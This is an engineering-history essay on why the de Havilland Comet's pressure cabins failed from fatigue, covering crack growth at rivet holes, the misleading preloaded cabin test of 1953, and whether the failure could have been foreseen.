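Engineers measure how long a metal lasts under repeated loads by loading similar specimens over and over, each to a chosen stress, and counting the cycles until each one breaks. They then plot the stress against the number of cycles to get a stress-life curve. Specimens under high stress break after a few thousand cycles, and those under low stress may last for millions.

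The corners of the Comet's windows were at the short-life end of the curve, which engineers in 1954 knew much less well than the long-life end. Engines, turbines and other fast machinery go through millions of cycles, so their designers keep the stress low. Hardly anyone designed a part to work at high stress for a few thousand cycles, the assessors noted, and failures of that kind were comparatively rare. They were also harder to recognise, because a crack that has grown for only a short time leaves fewer of the usual marks on the metal.

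High stress shortens the cabin's life in three ways. A crack starts sooner, and then it grows much faster, as Withey's fifth-power fit describes. It also becomes dangerous at a shorter length.

### Why the cracks began at bolts and rivets

Atkinson and colleagues found that every fatigue crack on G-ALYR began at a rivet hole a little way in from the edge of a window, although the highest measured stress was at the edge itself.

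A rivet hole concentrates stress in the skin, as a window does. Atkinson and colleagues thought it might triple the local stress. The surrounding stress at the outer row of rivets was about 20,000 lb per square inch, so the stress at the edge of a hole could have reached 60,000. This was higher than the stress at the edge of the window and close to the breaking strength of the alloy, though in practice the metal would probably have stretched a little before reaching that stress. The parts also rubbed against each other slightly as the cabin pressure rose and fell, which also helps cracks start. The rivets attached the frame that strengthened the window opening, so the reinforcement itself added stress concentrations.

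The shape of the rivet and bolt holes added to the stress. The fasteners were countersunk, meaning that their cone-shaped heads sat in matching recesses to keep the outside of the aircraft smooth. Wanhill and colleagues, drawing on a 1987 analysis by Swift, note that at the suspected bolt hole in the Elba aircraft the recess left a knife edge in both the skin and the reinforcing plate outside it. The hole was also next to a notch that let a stringer pass through one of the circular frames, and the notch further raised the stress at the nearest bolt. Swift also pointed out that bending in the skin would have made the stress on its inner surface significantly higher than the gauges on the outside could show. Designers of the time did not include this bending in their calculations.

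The way workers made the rivet holes may also have mattered. Withey blames punch riveting, forcing rivets through the skin, for small cracks around the holes. Mike Bowden, a junior member of the RAE's structures department in 1954, discusses the holes in *Learning from past mistakes*, a letter to the magazine of the Institution of Mechanical Engineers. He recalls that later work found punched holes more likely to start fatigue cracks than drilled ones. Bowden had left by then and was writing from memory, but the wreckage did contain several cracks from manufacture, including three in the plates around the roof windows.

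### From slow growth to sudden fracture

The best record of how a crack spread in a Comet cabin comes from tests on G-ALYR. The aircraft had made 747 pressurised flights when the RAE put it in a water tank. The engineers applied only cabin pressure, in cycles of about 65 seconds, and stopped at a total of 11,319 cycles, including the real flights. They inspected the cabin often, watched the growing cracks through an upside-down periscope and repaired most of the openings before the skin tore.

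The engineers saw the first crack after 5,248 cycles, at a passenger window near the rear of the wing. By the end, cracks had appeared at 16 corners of nine windows and two escape hatches. Most were about a quarter of an inch long when first seen, and they lengthened by about an inch in the next 500 cycles. After that they grew unevenly. A circular frame could delay a crack where rivets attached the skin to it, and one crack that ran into a rivet hole stayed there for more than 1,800 cycles. The frames made no difference where there were only bolts through the stringers.

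Most of the cracks that got past a frame were close to tearing the cabin open at about 6.5 in. Others became dangerous at about 3 in, before reaching a frame. Four times, the engineers misjudged the growth or could not watch every crack at once, and the skin tore. At one window, a crack that had taken hundreds of pressurisation cycles to reach 7.1 in grew to about 12 ft in a single cycle.

The length at which this happens is the critical crack length. Engineers today calculate it from a quantity called the stress intensity, K, which measures how severely a crack loads the metal at its tip:

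K = stress × √(π × a)

Here a is the length of the crack, measured from the hole where it began. Each metal has a limit for K, called its fracture toughness. While K is below this limit, the crack grows a little with each pressurisation cycle. When K reaches the limit, the crack spreads rapidly. Because K rises as the crack lengthens, the crack keeps spreading unless the load falls or it meets something stronger.

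Withey used five of the cracks that grew to failure, between 149 and 180 mm long, to estimate the toughness of the Comet's skin. The result was 49.5 MPa√m, or about 45,000 in units of pounds and inches. At the measured general stress of about 10,000 lb per square inch, the critical length is:

a = (45,000 / 10,000)² / π = 6.4 in

This is close to 165 mm, the figure Withey uses, but the agreement does not test the theory, since the toughness value came from the same cracks. By the same calculation, doubling the stress would reduce the critical length to a quarter, or 1.6 in. This helps to explain why some cracks became dangerous at 3 in, because they were still close to a window, where the stress was higher.

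The tests suggested that airline mechanics were unlikely to catch such cracks in service. By the time a crack was a quarter of an inch long, about 90 per cent of the cabin's life at that corner had gone. The RAE's engineers could see cracks of that size because they knew where to look and had stripped off the paint, but airline mechanics had neither advantage. Cracks probably also grew faster in service than they did in G-ALYR. A crack in G-ALYU, which the RAE had tested with wing loads as well as pressure, grew two to six times as fast as those in G-ALYR.

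### The life of the Elba crack

The crack in the roof of the Elba aircraft was harder to find than any of these because it grew in the skin under a reinforcing plate, where nobody could have seen it without taking the structure apart. Withey examined a replica of the broken surface under an electron microscope and found what was probably the original defect. It ran about 1.5 mm from the bolt hole through the countersunk part of the skin. The crack then turned across the direction of greatest stress.

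From there the crack grew in both directions along the top of the cabin. Its front end advanced toward the window, about 90 mm away, through metal under steadily higher stress. In Withey's account, the cabin tore when the crack reached the window, because the total length then exceeded the critical length.

Withey also calculated how long this should have taken. The crack-growth law gives the extra length for each flight, and adding up the flights gives the life of the cabin. He assumed a stress of 128 MPa, a starting crack of 1.5 mm and a final crack of 165 mm, and arrived at 1,272 flights. The aircraft had made 1,290. The same equation gives the length of the crack at any stage:

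| Pressurised flights | Calculated crack length |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 mm |
| 500 | 2.1 mm |
| 1,000 | 4.2 mm |
| 1,200 | 10 mm |
| 1,250 | 22 mm |
| 1,272 | 165 mm |

The crack hardly changed for most of the aircraft's life. It grew by less than 3 mm in the first 1,000 flights and by more than 140 mm in the last 22.

This also explains how the cabin passed its pressure test in November 1953. Judging by its flying hours, the aircraft had made roughly 1,120 flights by then, and by Withey's equation the crack was about 6 mm long. At the test pressure of 11 lb per square inch, the critical length would have been around 90 mm. Even if the stress near the window was well above the general level, a 6 mm crack was far too short to burst the cabin. The test could have revealed the crack only if it had been done within the last few flights before the crash.

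The calculated answer depends heavily on the assumptions, so the match between 1,272 and 1,290 is weaker evidence than it looks. Withey's 128 MPa is the calculated stress for a plain tube. With the measured 69 MPa, the same equation gives about 28,000 flights. The higher stress is reasonable for a place near a window, but a slightly different choice would have removed the match. The size of the first crack matters almost as much. *Fatigue Failure of the De-Havilland Comet-I* (Withey, 1997) estimated it at about 0.1 mm. With that size, the 2019 equation would give about 74,000 flights, so the earlier analysis presumably used a higher stress or a different growth law. The calculation does show that a small manufacturing flaw, growing at a plausible stress, could have destroyed the cabin in the time it took, but it can't show that the flaw was exactly 1.5 mm long.

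The crack's path also made it dangerous once it had grown. According to Wanhill and colleagues, Swift showed that the Comet's structure could have survived a large crack midway between the notches in the frames long enough for someone to notice it, but not one along the line of the notches, where the frames were weakest. Metal straps across the notches would have helped hold the skin together, but the Comet had none.

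### Why some cabins lasted longer than others

If fatigue destroyed both the Naples and Elba aircraft, cabin life varied widely. The Naples aircraft had made 900 pressurised flights and the Elba aircraft 1,290, while G-ALYU's cabin lasted for about 3,060.

Some of this scatter comes from slight differences in the thickness of the metal, the fit of the bolts and the condition of each hole. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's report, experience suggested that when the stress is high, the longest life in a large group will be at least nine times the shortest, with most lives somewhere near the middle. The longest life among the three Comets was only 3.4 times the shortest, which is why the early failures had not surprised Walker.

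By Withey's equation, a difference of about a millimetre in a flaw that nobody could see would be enough to produce such a range. With everything else unchanged, a starting crack of 0.84 mm gives a life of 3,060 flights, and one of 1.9 mm gives 900. This is only an illustration, since the test cabin broke at a different kind of opening under a different stress.

Tye objected that two failures at around 1,000 flights would be too great a coincidence. He was treating the 3,000 or so flights of the tank test as a fair average. The numbers partly support him. If 3,000 is the middle of a nine-to-one range, with equal ratios on either side, the range runs from 1,000 to 9,000 flights. The Elba aircraft would then be near the bottom, and the Naples aircraft just below the range. A second cabin that weak would be hard to put down to bad luck.

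The weak point in Tye's argument was that his average came from one cabin. The court held that a single test cannot show where in the range a specimen lies, and G-ALYU may have been unusually strong. If a typical cabin lasted about 1,700 flights, a nine-to-one range would run from about 570 to 5,100, and all three aircraft would fall well inside it. Walker's allowance for the gentler loads in the tank also lowers Tye's average to about 2,500.

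BOAC stopped flying Comets in April 1954, when only the weakest cabins had had time to fail. The cabins that failed were therefore bound to have shorter lives than average, and no special coincidence is needed to explain why they failed so early. Some of Tye's doubt remains, because two failures by 1,300 flights still suggest that the typical life was not very long.

In the later test on G-ALYR, the first crack was close to tearing the skin at 6,042 cycles, about twice the life of G-ALYU. If the Naples failure was also fatigue, the full range of cabin lives becomes 6.7 to 1, which confirms that cabins varied a great deal. But a second long-lived cabin also makes it harder to argue that G-ALYU was exceptionally strong. The comparison is not quite fair because G-ALYR was tested in the tank without wing loads, which Atkinson and colleagues thought shortened a cabin's life appreciably.

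The court relied on the wreckage and the elimination of other causes, not on statistics. If Withey has correctly identified the flaw at the bolt hole, Tye's coincidence is even less surprising, because an aircraft built with a crack in its roof was not an average Comet. There is no evidence of such a flaw in the Naples aircraft, and its 900 flights remain the hardest of the three figures to explain.

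### Square windows

The passenger windows were rectangles with rounded corners, not squares as the popular story has it. Aerossurance notes that the oval windows of later Comets may have encouraged the mistake. The story also wrongly blames the windows for the crashes. Neither of the two cabins whose point of failure is known broke at a passenger window.

The story about the windows has some basis. The RAE measured the highest stresses on G-ALYR at the passenger windows, and all six windows in the centre section had cracked by 8,941 cycles. G-ALYU also had cracks at several windows when the hatch failed. If Comets had kept flying, a passenger window might well have failed next. More rounded corners would have lowered the stress, but the rivets would have remained. The University of Cambridge's *Fatigue cracked fuselage of Comet 2 jet aircraft* shows a later Comet with rounded windows that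 also cracked under repeated pressurisation in a test, starting at rivet holes.

The court therefore blamed the general level of stress around the openings, which was too high for a cabin that had to last for years. Alfred Murphy, a professor of metallurgy at the University of Birmingham, told the court that he saw no need to look for the tiny defect that had started the crack, because several places were close to failing. With the stress so high, he said, the makers had set themselves the task of "guarding against most minute variations from the ideal".

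Tests on G-ALYR seem to count against this, because its roof had the same aerial windows as the Elba aircraft and they went through 11,319 cycles without a fatigue crack. The stress measured there, about 34,000 lb per square inch, was also lower than at the worst passenger window, although the gauges were on the reinforcing plate and not on the skin beneath. So the design alone did not make every Comet break at that point after 1,300 flights. Some local flaw probably determined which cabin failed there, and when.

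But how much a flaw matters depends on the stress around it. Designers could lower that stress by using thicker skin, even though builders could not make thousands of holes without a few small cracks. According to Withey's equation, the same 1.5 mm crack at half the stress would have taken about 40,000 flights to break the cabin, four times as many as de Havilland expected a Comet to make.

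## Why the maker's tests gave false assurance

De Havilland expected each Comet to make about 10,000 pressurised flights over ten years. In 1953 its engineers put a section of cabin through about 18,000 pressure cycles before the skin failed, and the company took this as proof that the design was safe. Four months later the Elba aircraft burst after 1,290 flights. The test section no longer behaved like an airliner's cabin, probably because the engineers had earlier applied very high pressures to check its strength.

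### The test programme

British rules required a cabin to show no permanent deformation at the proof pressure, 1.33P. At the design pressure, 2P, the metal was allowed to reach the limit of its strength. International rules and the British rules for military transports used the same figures. De Havilland designed the Comet's cabin for 2.5P and tested it to 2P (16.5 lb per square inch) instead of 1.33P (11 lb per square inch).

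For these tests the company built two lengths of cabin. The front section, 26 ft long, ran from the nose almost to the wing's front spar (its forward main beam) and had typical windows, hatches and a door. The centre section, 24 ft long, included the large opening where the wing passes through the fuselage. Engineers also tested window panes, and panels about 3 ft square that each contained a window, to very high pressures. The panels withstood nearly 20 lb per square inch, about 2.4P.

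Engineers loaded the front section to pressures between P and 2P about 30 times, then applied slightly more than P another 2,000 times. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's report, they ran the 2,000 cycles to check that the cabin would hold air reliably, not to test it for fatigue, but the result added to their confidence in the structure.

Until mid-1952, de Havilland did not realise that a pressure cabin might need its own precautions against fatigue. Harper, the chief structural engineer, came across the question on a government committee on Royal Air Force transports. That October the committee drafted a requirement for cabins to withstand 10,000 applications of 1.25P, or 1.25 times the working pressure. In June 1953 the Air Registration Board proposed 15,000 applications for civil aircraft. The number of applications represented the flights in an aircraft's life,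 and the extra 25% pressure allowed for variation in fatigue life.

De Havilland responded in July by testing the front section again, applying P about 16,000 times. At that time, no Comet had flown more than 2,500 hours, or roughly 800 pressurised flights. By September the section had gone through 18,000 cycles in total. The test ended when the skin failed from fatigue at the corner of a window, starting from a small defect.

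The engineers had seen a Comet cabin fail by fatigue at a window corner before either Mediterranean accident. But the failure came so far beyond the aircraft's planned life that it reassured them.

De Havilland's test was also milder than the one the Board had proposed, because it used a pressure of P instead of 1.25P. On Withey's fifth-power fit, a crack grows about three times as fast at the higher pressure, so the Board's 15,000 cycles at 1.25P would lengthen it as much as about 46,000 at P. De Havilland ran 18,000 cycles, about 40 per cent of that number. The company made no separate allowance for scatter, and its only margin was the difference between the 18,000 cycles and the 10,000 flights it planned.

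Accounts of the programme disagree about the numbers, even within the court's report:

| Account | Loadings well above P | Repeated loadings |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation, history of the project | about 30 between P and 2P | 2,000 at "rather over P", then about 16,000 at P; total given as 18,000 at P |
| The same report, assessors' memorandum | no figure | 16,000 at just over P |
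| The same report, discussion of preloading | two at 2P and nearly 20 between P and 2P | more than 16,000 |
| FAA | about 30 between P and 2P | 2,000 at rather over P, then 16,000 at P |
| Withey | both sections tested to 2P | front section 18,000 at P, centre section 16,000 at P |

The total of 18,000 probably combines the 2,000 early cycles with the 16,000 of 1953. Withey's version assigns the two figures to different sections, so it is harder to reconcile with the court's, which places both series on the front section. The accounts agree that the front section had been pressurised to 2P before the 1953 test and then lasted at least 16,000 cycles.

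### What surviving 2P seemed to prove

De Havilland tested the cabin to twice its working pressure partly because it feared that the windows and doors might be weak. It also believed that a cabin that survived this test undamaged would not fail by fatigue at that working pressure. The Air Registration Board and other experts shared this belief.

De Havilland put the stress near the window corners at 28,000 lb per square inch, less than half the alloy's strength. A successful test at 2P seemed to confirm this, since metal that can hold twice the load should be working at no more than half its strength. Lower stress also means a longer fatigue life, so it was plausible that a large margin of strength would also protect against fatigue.

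But overstressed metal at a corner stretches and passes load to the skin around it, so the cabin could hold 2P even though the peak stress at P was about 43,000. The court's assessors noted that the permanent stretch was too small to see, so a cabin could look undamaged after the test even when the metal at its corners had passed its elastic limit (the point beyond which metal does not spring back fully).

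Even if normal flight had stressed every part of the skin to less than half its strength, the test would not have shown how many flights the skin could withstand, because aluminium alloys can fail by fatigue even at low stress. Two loadings to 2P, or even 30, do little to show the effect of 10,000 loadings to P.

The 1953 test applied the working pressure thousands of times to a real piece of Comet structure, which should have filled that gap. The result was misleading, largely because of what the engineers had already done to the specimen.

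### How one high load can lengthen fatigue life

Preloading means loading a specimen above its working load before a fatigue test. It can lengthen the specimen's fatigue life if it permanently stretches the metal at its most stressed points.

A simplified calculation shows how this works at the corner of a window. It uses a yield stress of 50,000 lb per square inch, the level at which the metal begins to stretch permanently. It also treats the metal as perfectly plastic, meaning that beyond this point it stretches without taking any more stress. Neither assumption is exactly true of the Comet's alloy.

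At P the stress at the corner is 43,000, which is below the yield stress, so the metal springs back when the pressure falls and the stress returns to zero. At 2P the stress would reach 86,000 if the metal remained elastic, but in this example the metal stretches once the stress reaches 50,000.

When the engineers release the pressure, most of the skin is still elastic and shrinks back to its original size. The corner metal is now slightly too long for its place, so the surrounding skin squeezes it. The stress at the corner falls by the full 86,000, from 50,000 to −36,000 (negative stress is compression). The next time the cabin reaches P, the pressure adds 43,000 and the stress rises only to 7,000.

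| Highest pressure applied earlier | Stress if the metal stayed elastic | Stress actually reached | Stress after release | Stress when P returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 43,000 | 43,000 | 0 | 43,000 |
| 1.33P | 57,300 | 50,000 | −7,300 | 35,700 |
| 2P | 86,000 | 50,000 | −36,000 | 7,000 |

The stress still changes by 43,000 in each cycle, but in the corner preloaded to 2P, most of that change happens while the metal is under compression. A crack grows mainly when the load pulls its faces apart. In the preloaded corner, the faces stay pressed together until the pressure is close to P, and even then the pull is weak.

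The middle row of the table applies to the aircraft lost off Elba and near Naples and to G-ALYU, the aircraft in the Farnborough tank, because all three had been checked at 1.33P. On these assumptions, such a check would lower the later peak stress by about a sixth. The test at 2P would lower it by about five-sixths, but no Comet in service had ever been pressurised to 2P.

A different yield stress would change the size of the effect but not its direction. Atkinson and colleagues give the minimum that the specification allowed, about 44,800 lb per square inch for a permanent stretch of 0.1 per cent. At that value, the preloaded corner would reach only 1,800 at P. At 60,000, it would reach 17,000, still well under half of 43,000. Because the example assumes perfect plasticity, a single loading to 2P produces the whole effect, so it hardly matters whether the real specimen was loaded to that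 level twice or more often.

The example greatly exaggerates the benefit. The test section lasted about six times as long as G-ALYU. If only the pulling part of the stress made cracks grow, then by Withey's fit they would have grown nearly 9,000 times more slowly in the preloaded corner, and the section would never have failed. Real metal hardens as it stretches, and the compressed area is small, so a crack can grow out of that area into skin under ordinary tension. The cracks in G-ALYR also began at rivet holes, where the stresses were different from those at the edge of the window.

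Later accounts explain the benefit in other ways. The FAA attributes it to cold-working, meaning that permanent stretching changed the metal's properties and made the corners more resistant to fatigue. Withey thinks the 2P test probably deformed any cracks already present and made them less damaging. Both effects could have occurred along with the compression, since all three depend on the metal stretching at high pressure.

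The assessors accepted that nobody could prove directly what had happened in the 1953 specimen, but they had no doubt that preloading at least partly explained why it outlasted G-ALYU by so much. Engineers already understood the general process and had sometimes used it deliberately to make parts last longer. Some had suggested treating pressure cabins this way, though the assessors warned of difficulties and dangers.

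Researchers were studying how preloading affects the fatigue life of aircraft structures in the same period. *Interim Report on Fatigue Characteristics of a Typical Metal Wing* describes fatigue tests on 72 wings from P-51D Mustang fighters, some with preloads of various sizes and some with none. The British Aeronautical Research Council published Heywood's *The influence of pre-loading on the fatigue life of aircraft components* (1955).

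### Differences between the specimens and the aircraft

The test sections also differed from a complete cabin. Each was open at one or both ends, so engineers had to close it with a stiff bulkhead, or end wall, to make it hold pressure. A stiff wall restrains the skin next to it as the rest of the cabin expands, and so changes the stresses there. The windows that most concerned the court were in the front section, rather close to its bulkhead. Neither section had the full number of windows and other openings.

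De Havilland mounted the small panels on a stiff steel box, which did not hold their edges as the surrounding skin, frames and stringers would have in an aircraft. The panels withstood nearly 20 lb per square inch, which reassured the company, but the assessors could not say how the box had affected the result. They also could not tell whether the bulkheads made the test sections stronger or weaker than a complete cabin. The court recommended a static test of a whole cabin, partly to settle such doubts.

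The 1953 test also left out the loads that wings and landing gear put on a fuselage. Atkinson and colleagues left them out too when they tested G-ALYR, so a rough comparison is possible. G-ALYR's complete cabin lasted about 6,000 cycles, twice as long as G-ALYU did with wing loads and a third as long as de Havilland's section.

The missing flight loads might therefore account for a factor of about two in the gap between 3,060 and 18,000 cycles, and preloading and the bulkheads for a factor of about three. These proportions are very uncertain because there was only one cabin of each kind and so much natural scatter. But G-ALYR suggests that preloading was not the whole explanation.

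### Harper's margin

At the inquiry, Hall suggested that the earlier high loads had lengthened the life of the 1953 specimen. Harper answered that he was aware of the possibility but had accepted the result because it amply covered the flights that Comets had made by then and would make soon. The court found this reasonable given what engineers knew at the time.

The test section had lasted more than 22 times the roughly 800 flights that the most-used Comet had made by July 1953. Preloading alone would have made the result dangerous only if it had lengthened the section's life more than twentyfold, and the comparison with G-ALYR suggests a much smaller effect.

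But the margin also had to cover every other difference between the test section and the weakest aircraft in the fleet, and the effects of those differences multiply. Suppose the section was in the middle of the nine-to-one range of cabin lives. The weakest cabin would then last a third as long, or 6,000 cycles. If ordinary flight loads halve that, 3,000 remain, and if preloading had tripled the test result, the estimate falls to 1,000. The Naples aircraft had made 900 flights when it crashed, and the Elba aircraft 1,290. These factors are rough and come from tests and evidence that Harper did not have in 1953, but none is unusual.

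Harper's argument also covered only the near future, but the assessors recorded that de Havilland felt confident of a safe life well beyond ten years. The test result was only 1.8 times de Havilland's target of 10,000 flights, a margin too small to cover even the variation in fatigue life between cabins.

The FAA regards the choice of specimen as the significant misstep in the test programme. De Havilland presumably reused the front section because it already had one, fitted with bulkheads and ready to test. Bent points out in *Testing the Comet*, a letter to the magazine of the Institution of Mechanical Engineers, that modern programmes use one test item for static loads and another for fatigue. A British rule of 1956 required an unused cabin for the fatigue test.

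De Havilland's extra test at 2P correctly showed that the cabin could bear a high load, but it also changed the metal at the window corners. The fatigue test that followed therefore measured the life of a cabin unlike any in service. If de Havilland had tested only to the 1.33P that the existing rules required, the specimen would have been much closer in condition to its customers' aircraft and would probably have failed sooner in 1953.

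## Whether the failure could have been foreseen

Engineers had some reason to foresee the Comet's failure. They had studied fatigue for generations and had seen it break the wings of airliners. By June 1953 the Air Registration Board had proposed a fatigue test for cabins, which the Comet would probably have failed. People often say that nobody could have foreseen the failure because no airliner had flown in such conditions before, and the FAA comes close to this view when it explains the lack of precursor events by the newness of the technology. This view is partly right, since fatigue had not yet burst the cabin of any airliner in service, as far as anyone knew.

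### What engineers knew about fatigue

Engineers knew about fatigue long before the Comet, and Aerossurance lists the belief that it was unknown among the common misconceptions about the aircraft. Wilhelm Albert, a German mining official, published the first article on fatigue in 1837, and in the 1840s engineers in France and Britain traced railway failures to it. In their note for the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's report, the court's assessors described the principles of designing against fatigue as simple and widely known. A designer had to keep the highest stress low enough for the number of times the part would be loaded, a limit that only experiments could establish, and allow for stress concentrations and scatter.

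The assessors named pressure cabins among the structures these principles covered, but they wrote this after the accidents, when the connection was easier to see.

Fatigue had also caused fatal accidents. In January 1945 a Stinson airliner crashed in Australia, killing ten people. L. P. Coombes, of Australia's Aeronautical Research Laboratories, later recalled that the laboratory's analysis had confirmed a fatigue failure in a welded tube in the wing. According to the Aviation Safety Network, the country's Department of Civil Aviation then began to calculate a safe retirement life for metal aircraft on the Australian register. From 1950 Alf Payne and W. W. Johnston led a programme that tested 222 Mustang wings under repeated loads over 12 years, according to the Defence Science and Technology Group's *Aircraft fatigue*.

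In August 1948 a Martin 2-0-2, a new American airliner, lost a wing in a thunderstorm in the Midwest, killing all 37 people on board. Investigators found a fatigue crack where the wing joined the fuselage. *The Comet Inquiry* (2025), a critical blog essay on the British hearings, notes that fatigue threatened the 2-0-2's wing spars much earlier than metallurgists had expected. The Comet's cabin later had the same problem, a fatigue life far shorter than experts expected of a new design in a strong aluminium alloy. In October 1951 a de Havilland Dove, a small airliner from the Comet's maker, lost a wing to fatigue near Kalgoorlie in Western Australia, killing seven people.

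According to the Ministry's report, designers and airlines realised between 1949 and 1951 that an aircraft's structure has a limited life, after turbulence had broken the wings of some transport aircraft unexpectedly early. They accepted that wings needed tests under repeated loads, and de Havilland worked closely with the RAE to test the Comet's wing. When the Comet entered service, de Havilland already regarded fatigue as a danger and knew how to test for it, but it had applied that knowledge to the wing.

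According to the FAA, British rules also included a general requirement, revised in January 1948, that the chance of "disastrous fatigue failure of the primary structure" must be extremely remote. The FAA suggests that the Comet failed to comply. But the rules did not require a fatigue test of a complete fuselage, so neither de Havilland nor the Board had to find out whether a cabin met this standard.

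### Nevil Shute's *No Highway*

In 1948, a year before the first Comet flew, the novelist Nevil Shute, who had once worked for de Havilland as an engineer, published *No Highway*. Its hero, a researcher called Theodore Honey, believes that the tail of a new airliner, the Reindeer, will break from fatigue after about 1,400 hours in the air, but nobody takes him seriously. On his way to examine a crashed Reindeer in Canada, he discovers halfway across the Atlantic that he is aboard another Reindeer, which has already flown for almost 1,400 hours.

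John Lienhard, in the University of Houston's *The Comet Failures*, asks how Shute could have anticipated the disaster. He accepts the explanation of Henry Petroski, a writer on engineering failures, that Shute had good engineering instincts and that following them led him to the kind of failure the Comet later suffered.

Shute's novel resembles the Comet crashes less than it first seems to. His airliner fails in the tail, and nothing in the plot depends on cabin pressure. The novel's figure of 1,400 hours is close to the Elba aircraft's 1,290 flights, but well below the hours flown by either the Elba aircraft (3,681) or the Naples aircraft (about 2,704). The novel therefore doesn't show that anyone expected a cabin to burst, but it does show that in 1948 a bestseller could be about fatigue destroying a new airliner early in its life while the experts remained confident.

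### The draft rules of 1952 and 1953

The draft rules are stronger evidence because they dealt with cabins. Harper's committee on military transports wrote the first of them in October 1952, only five months after Comets began carrying passengers and nine months before de Havilland began its own fatigue test of the cabin.

The Board's paper of June 1953 also suggested that some parts, such as riveted joints and the frames of doors and windows, might need to withstand 3P to survive repeated loading. De Havilland had designed the Comet's cabin for 2.5P. Seven months before the Elba accident, the Board had therefore identified the kinds of place where Comet cabins would crack. But the paper raised the need for greater strength only as a possibility, and no cabin failure had yet provided evidence for it.

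The proposed test would probably have exposed the weakness, even on the section of cabin that de Havilland had already loaded to 2P. By Withey's fit, the section would have lasted about 5,900 cycles at 1.25P, the test pressure in both drafts, instead of 18,000 at P. The Board wanted 15,000 cycles, and the earlier draft specified 10,000. G-ALYU, which had never been loaded to 2P, would have lasted about 1,000. These estimates are rough, because the fit describes how cracks grow and leaves out the time they take to start, but the shortfall is large.

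Such a result might not have saved the Elba aircraft. Since the extra pressure already allowed for scatter, engineers could have read 5,900 cycles as a safe life of about 5,900 flights, and no Comet had made more than about 800. De Havilland might reasonably have kept the existing aircraft flying while it strengthened the cabin over the next few years. But after Elba the Abell Committee would have had a failed cabin test, instead of one that seemed to rule out cabin fatigue, and would have found it much harder to recommend a return to service. The Naples flight might never have taken place.

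### Why the cabin seemed safe

Engineers who worried about fatigue had good reasons to look at the wing first. The accidents they knew about had started in wings, and, as Abell pointed out, gusts load a wing far more often than pressurisation loads a cabin. Gusts are also most severe near the ground and in the tropics, where Comets often flew.

Counting loads was misleading because the stress of each load affects crack growth much more than the number of loads does. In Withey's fit, the crack growth from each load rises with the fifth power of the stress, so one load lengthens a crack as much as 32 loads at half the stress, or about 1,000 at a quarter of the stress. Researchers did not publish the first methods for predicting crack growth until 1961, so nobody could have made this calculation in 1952. Engineers also had little experience of parts that fail after a few thousand heavy loads.

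People who worked on the investigation remembered the result as a surprise. Bowden, the former junior member of the RAE's structures department, agreed in his letter to the Institution of Mechanical Engineers' magazine that this kind of fatigue "was not understood at the time". His head of department, Walker, wrote in *Pressure-cabin Fatigue* (1956) that the Comet tests had shown that cabin life was possibly "more critical than had generally been supposed". The court described a short cabin life as contrary to "all previous belief".

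Boeing and the US Air Force also relied on static tests, as de Havilland had. The Air Force accepted the B-47, a jet bomber of the same period, on the basis of a static test in 1950, which Wanhill and colleagues describe as the normal approach of the time. The aircraft continued to fly for three years after the Comet report came out. In early 1958 fatigue destroyed four B-47s, two of them after fewer than 1,300 flying hours.

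The Air Registration Board's agreement with de Havilland is weaker evidence that the belief was sound, because the Board had not formed its opinion of the Comet entirely independently. Manufacturers held four of the 18 seats on its council, and it left most detailed inspection to the makers' own staff, though the court thought this arrangement satisfactory. Lord Brabazon also belonged to both bodies that advised the minister to let Comets fly again in March 1954, as chairman of the Registration Board and a member of the Air Safety Board.

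Sir Arnold Hall, who would lead the investigation a month later, was also a member of the Air Safety Board. He soon produced an approximate calculation that supported a high stress at the window corners. If he had no reason to make that calculation in March, the danger can't have been obvious even to someone well able to work it out.

De Havilland needed to find out whether a cabin would safely last 10,000 flights, and it could have done so by testing an unused specimen, without any theory of crack growth. Withey concludes that the combined effect of high stress and manufacturing flaws was beyond the science of the early 1950s. That conclusion is fair if the problem is predicting when a particular cabin would burst, but de Havilland didn't need to predict a failure at 1,290 flights.

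### Whether anyone was to blame

The court found that the Elba accident was not due to negligence or any other wrongful act. The dispute at the inquiry was about whether de Havilland should have known more. Nobody accused the company or any other party of knowingly taking unnecessary risks.

Most of the criticism concerned the stress at the window corners, which the company had not tried to calculate precisely. The court accepted that de Havilland had made its calculations to prepare for tests, and that this was good engineering practice at the time. It also refused to blame the company for using few strain gauges or for believing that a static test would protect against fatigue. Even the RAE did not measure the stress on G-ALYU until the cabin had burst, partly because fitting gauges in so many places would have taken a long time.

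The court applied the same reasoning to the cracks that workers had made in the plates around the Elba aircraft's roof windows. De Havilland's inspectors and designers had approved drilling holes to treat the cracks. This was the usual repair, and it would have been suitable if the stress had been as low as the company believed. Since the court did not blame De Havilland for misjudging the stress, it could not blame the company for a repair based on that judgement.

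The finding therefore depended heavily on whether de Havilland could have known the stress, and the report gives some support to the company's critics. Lord Cohen wrote that methods of calculating the stress in a pressure cabin already existed and that designers could usefully apply them more widely.

*The Comet Inquiry* is harsher, arguing that de Havilland may have built the Comet too lightly and should have known it. It says that Hall's calculations implied a safe life of about 1,200 pressure cycles. It also describes an agreed statement, read to the court, in which the parties accepted that neither side's calculations contained mathematical errors and treated the precise stress as irrelevant to the inquiry. De Havilland called Hall's methods valuable and new. This sounds to the author like an agreement not to sue.

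The essay offers no direct evidence of such a bargain. It also wrongly gives the Comet's cabin pressure as 10 lb per square inch and mixes up the number of flights with the number of hours. Hall had the advantage of knowing that a cabin had burst, and roughly where. But he used solutions that others had already worked out, so a designer who suspected the window corners could probably have reached a similar answer before 1954.

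Engineers have continued to argue about the company's competence. Alec Collins accused de Havilland of an "inability to design a simple pressure vessel". Bent called this unfair, because the company had tested the cabin beyond what the rules required while regulators were still trying to keep up with a new field. Bent has the better argument about the company's effort. Collins also overlooks the windows, hatches and rivets when he calls the pressure vessel "simple".

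The court's finding that nobody was at fault does not establish that nobody could have foreseen the failure. Negligence depends on how someone's conduct compares with what competent people were doing at the time. De Havilland followed accepted practice and in several respects exceeded it, so the court had good grounds for its finding. But a whole industry can share a mistaken belief, and then each company may act reasonably while all of them miss a danger they had the means to discover.

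The court did see room for improvement in how people shared knowledge. Some evidence suggested that before 1954 the Comet's developers had made too little use of the "unrivalled facilities" of the RAE, Britain's main centre for aviation research. Cohen thought this might be an exaggeration, since the RAE's staff knew the Board's staff well and the RAE had a representative on the committee that prepared the Board's requirements, but he still recommended closer links. Because the Comet was a civil aircraft, the RAE had known almost nothing before April 1954 about how de Havilland designed it. The RAE had advised only on fatigue in the wing, not in the cabin, where the failure occurred.

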